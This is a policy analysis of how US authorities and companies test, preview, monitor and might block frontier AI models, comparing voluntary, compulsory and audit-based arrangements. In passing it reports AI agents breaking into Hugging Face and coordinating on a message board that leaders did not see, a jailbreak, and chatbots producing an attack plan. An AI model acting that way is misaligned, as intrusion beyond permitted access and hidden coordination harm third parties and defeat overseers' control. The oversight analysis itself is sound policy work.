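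TechRadar's columnist objected that the document gives no guidance to the companies that agents attack. He has a point, since Hugging Face was not training or evaluating an agent when OpenAI's agents broke in. Under the practices, developers should notify such companies and share timelines and transcripts with them, which would at least shorten delays like the Australian one. A National Law Review article predicted that the practices would become a benchmark for judging whether a developer had acted reasonably, which could give them some force in lawsuits and contracts even though they are voluntary.

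### How to catch more

The most direct way to address the timing problem is to give government testers earlier access. They could examine research models during training, including those a company does not intend to sell. They would need a way to choose which models to test, because a large developer trains many and most never matter to anyone outside the company. The models would also be less finished, and each additional test would add some risk of an escape.

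Outsiders can quickly do useful work inside a company if it cooperates. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. But they arrived after the attack, and OpenAI chose which dates they investigated and could redact non-public information from their report.

Repeated tests deal with changing versions better than a single test does. OpenAI reran GAO's requests on Astra, which refused the prompts that had led to three responses that broke OpenAI's policies. GAO did not verify OpenAI's check. Repeating old tests is a good way to show whether a known problem has come back, but it is much less likely to reveal a new one.

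Monitoring after release can catch some of what both kinds of test miss. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. In preliminary experiments, its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it examined. But speed matters as much as detection. One company suspended a GAO investigator's account only after the testing had ended, when the investigator already had the plan.

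An incomplete test can still be useful. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and fixing them protected customers regardless of what else its team had overlooked. But failed attempts to find flaws never prove that a model is safe, so previews give officials better grounds for delaying a model than for clearing it.

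## Who should test, and who should decide?

A preview involves four jobs: measuring what the model can do, choosing its first users, deciding whether to release it, and checking afterwards whether those judgments were sound. In 2026 the US government took part in the first three, through offices that mostly answer to the president, but nobody was clearly responsible for the fourth.

Testers need security clearances and no stake in the result. A developer's own staff know the model best but want it to pass. Private testing firms are more neutral, but Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that they lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That leaves a government laboratory, which can borrow specialists from the intelligence agencies for the classified parts of the testing.

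Whoever chooses the first users needs to know who maintains software that millions of people rely on, and which hospitals or utilities could soon put a model to good use. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, works with such organisations, and the developer knows its customers. Intelligence officials can check the proposed users for foreign ties without drawing up the list.

Whoever decides whether to release a model has to weigh the danger against what users and defenders lose by waiting, which test results alone can't settle. If the government makes that decision, officials with clear legal authority should make it, and they should have to give reasons. They should not also run the tests, since a tester who has promised a company its launch date will find it awkward to report a serious problem. Anyone who checks the model afterwards should have had no part in clearing it. The GAO had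 that independence when it covertly tested four chatbots in 2026, because it works for Congress.

The GPT-5.6 preview did not clearly separate testing from deciding. Officials were involved in the testing, the customer list and the clearance, but they insisted that release was the company's decision, so none of them has had to defend that decision in public.

### A testing centre on $10 million a year

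The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, is the obvious body to measure models, but it has little money and no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If a cleared specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, which is a guess, the entire budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

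The supply of people probably limits testing more than the cost of running it. An attempt on a British cyber range costs a few hundred dollars, but someone has to examine what the model did. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on evaluating AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent may complete the booking but make a huge mistake along the way, which an evaluator who checks only the booking will miss.

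The director appointed to run the centre in April lost his job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director of the centre since then. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The centre had stopped publishing reports by August, so the new arrangement probably was not the cause.

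A reasonable argument for bringing the testing centre closer to the president is that it might gain prominence and perhaps money. In June Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Fable 5 in a letter that cited no test by his own department's centre. Had the centre been better connected, officials might at least have consulted it first.

The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the budget. In June a bipartisan House draft proposed to establish the centre in law and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Members voting on a tenfold increase will want to see what the centre has found, and a centre that reports privately to the White House has less to show them.

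The informality is the most worrying part. If CAISSI warned the White House about a model and officials cleared it anyway, there might be no document that a committee or court could request. A written report to the same office would have as much influence and leave a record.

### The NSA's two uses for a flaw

The NSA has the money and classified knowledge that CAISI lacks, but it also has its own uses for what a preview reveals. A model that finds many security flaws is valuable to both its defensive and its intelligence staff. The defensive staff want flaws repaired because American systems probably contain them too, while the intelligence staff may want some left unpatched so they can get into foreign governments' networks.

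This conflict has caused harm before. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers around the world, including many in English hospitals, using an exploit that Microsoft said had been stolen from the NSA. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Later that year the White House published the rules of an interagency board that decides whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret. It is unclear whether flaws that officials find while previewing a company's model go to that board.

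There is no public evidence that the NSA has used a preview to collect flaws for its own operations, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it had. The risk is smaller when the agency measures models, since its experience of attacking networks qualifies it for that work. It might set its threshold low to get early access to more models, but that would mostly take up developers' time. The conflict of interest is more serious in choosing who uses a model first. A software company that gets a model early will repair its products, and the NSA may be using some of the flaws the company repairs.

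In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu identified another conflict. The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

Secrecy makes both conflicts harder to check. Some secrecy is necessary, because a developer that knew the NSA's test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed record of a successful attack would help criminals. But Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions with such public consequences "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

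The same article compared AI testing to car safety testing, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. Crash data doesn't help attackers, but a transcript of a model breaking into a network might, so the comparison supports publishing scores and conclusions more than full records. UK AISI already publishes scores for the same companies' models, which makes it hard to argue that all the American scores must stay secret.

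Toh also objected to who is in charge. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials. Toh saw the choice of Clayton and of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as a sign that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He has a point, though the leaders also include Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission protects consumers. All four report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, so the force adds no independence from the White House.

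### Written criteria and outside assessors

Liu's proposal keeps the voluntary system but makes two changes. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres work mainly for the government and do not depend on developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final determination.

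The criteria are the stronger half of the plan. With a written rule about foreign ties, Anthropic could have checked the South Korean telecommunications firm against it before adding the firm to the Mythos list. A hospital that officials turned down could also compare its case with the criteria.

Liu conceded that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but thought this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and staff. A stronger objection is that the assessors would be independent of the developers but not of the NSA. The centres Liu named already work with the agencies whose benchmark they would be checking. One of these centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, has done research for the NSA for decades. Assessors would be freer to disagree with the agencies if they also sent their findings to Congress.

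### Compulsory tests

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, which makes mandatory testing more likely. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, requested the GAO's covert tests of chatbots. When the GAO published the results, she promised that one of her first hearings in January would be on AI risks, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reported that she also raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release.

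Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the most detailed plan on 10 November. Under their American AI Security Act, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to examine whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

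The bill would let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That protects companies from officials who don't answer, but an agency without enough staff would let models through unexamined. Workload could be a serious problem because companies update their models often. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, and a full 60-day review would have taken up most of that gap.

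Gottheimer's bill would also give the NSA more power without addressing its conflict of interest. Other lawmakers want different agencies to run the tests. Senator Maria Cantwell wants federal experts, including those at the national laboratories, to lead them. In EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she opposed letting companies certify themselves. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* described Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2025 proposal for a compulsory programme at the Energy Department, which runs those laboratories. Senator Mark Warner prefers a process led by NIST.

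The Energy Department is probably the best of these hosts for weapons tests, because its laboratories employ nuclear weapons experts and it does not collect intelligence by breaking into foreign networks. But the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would keep a system off the market until its developer had shown that it complied with the programme, so a slow department could delay a harmless one for months.

### Powers to stop a release

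Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded to Trump's June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model after a third party has assessed it.

The main objection to letting officials block models is that they could use this power against a company they dislike. Anthropic is especially aware of this risk after the restrictions on Fable 5, but officials imposed those under powers they already had. A narrow new power might be safer for developers than the broad existing ones, provided that Congress also limited those.

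Several bills would grant a version of this power. The FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Fable 5 jailbreak would hardly meet that standard, but the secretary would decide whether a model meets it, so the protection it offers would depend on how closely a court could review that decision.

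The secretary's power would cover internal use as well as release, so it could have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the damage in the July attack on Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a system after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it might not have covered that model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others.

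Rep. Pramila Jayapal has proposed a licensing framework, not yet introduced as a bill, under which AI companies would need a federal charter and high-risk systems would need approval before release. Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A vote in Congress would be more public than a call from the White House, but politics would still influence the decision.

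### National rules

OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules. It has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. For a developer, one set of federal rules is easier to follow than 50 sets of state rules and more predictable than phone calls from officials.

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed bill of this kind. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also stop states from adding their own obligations in several of these areas. The strongest objection to the bill is that states could not correct the federal rules there if they turned out to be weak.

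Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who helped write the bill, has since proposed overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal ones. Obernolte, the lead Republican, has not agreed, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. She will probably need some Republican votes, because her party will have only 56 Senate seats, ending debate on a bill normally takes 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

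### Evaluators and auditors whom the companies let in

In September Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic planned to provide desks, entry badges and company laptops, and Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*.

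Embedded evaluators could see what a preview misses, including models that a company never plans to sell. A team working inside OpenAI in May might have heard about the agents' message board two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Some employees knew about the board, but the news did not reach the right leaders, so an embedded evaluator would have needed the authority to report the problem to someone senior or outside the company.

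The Associated Press noted that AI companies can limit embedded evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. American bank regulators also station examiners inside the largest banks, but the law entitles those examiners to see the bank's records, and the bank can't remove them. Embedded evaluators would be much more useful with the same protections. They might also grow too friendly with people they see every day, so companies should rotate them.

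The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, relies on company control as well. The signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised four layers of control, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

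- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use;
- an internal team to make sure that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them;
- an independent committee of its own board of directors to oversee all of this.

The administration met the companies on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have its board committee meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably audit against.

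Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. By November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that is too critical. The company's directors also answer to shareholders, not to the people a model might harm.

Public companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. But the law requires those audits, and since 2002 a separate oversight board has inspected the auditors. The accord has nothing similar, though the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress decided to do that, the accord could become a useful first draft of the legislation.

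Auditors hired by companies still could not replace government testers. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights non-profit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. Those evaluators can check whether a developer follows its own procedures, while government testers can use classified information and compare rival models.

### Investigating what went wrong

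The ROOT CAUSE Act, which House Republicans introduced in November, fits the fourth job, checking afterwards. It would create a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent more. The board could not impose rules, and nobody would face liability because of its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

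Those limits would probably help, because engineers speak more freely to investigators who can't punish them. Placing the board inside CISA is less suitable, because CISA helps run the preview system and the board might have to decide whether its own host had missed a warning. The board would also need a majority vote to open a case, so it could end up not investigating politically awkward ones. A board outside CISA that opened a case automatically after any serious incident would avoid both problems.

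### Favour, size and refusal

Any arrangement has to deal with officials who favour some companies, rules that suit large firms better than small ones, and developers that decline to take part.

| Arrangement | Political favour | Advantage to large firms | Developers who decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present voluntary framework | Hard to detect, since the rules are secret | Large; invited companies have seen the rules | No penalty in the order, but officials have other ways to press them |
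| Published criteria and outside assessors | Lower for the choice of partners | Smaller, since anyone can read the criteria | Not solved |
| Compulsory NSA review | Deadlines help, but recommendations could still vary by company | Some, because large firms can better afford to wait | Solved for developers under US law |
| Power to block a model | High unless courts can review each order | Small, if only the most capable models count | Solved for developers under US law |
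| National rules with audits | Lower, because written duties apply to everyone | Depends on how duties vary with size | Mostly solved |
| Embedded evaluators | Low, since officials have no role | Large; a small firm can't easily host a team | Not solved |
| White House accord | Some, because signing is a way to please the president | Large; six big companies signed | Not solved |

Favouritism is the hardest problem to remove because it can persist even under good rules. In 2026 the administration banned Anthropic's models from federal agencies during a contract dispute, and no testing law would have prevented that. Requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal would at least make unequal treatment visible.

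Exempting small firms can also exempt highly capable models. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the Act would apply only if the company earned at least $500 million from it the previous year. Read literally, the revenue condition excludes new models, which have earned nothing yet, and models whose weights the developer gives away. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the danger better than one based on revenue, but a developer would not know until late in development whether the law applied to it.

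Mandatory reviews also have limited reach abroad. Congress can require a review before a foreign company sells access to a model in the United States, but a Chinese developer can publish a model's weights without US approval. Gottheimer's companion bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal devices, but private American companies and criminals could still download them.
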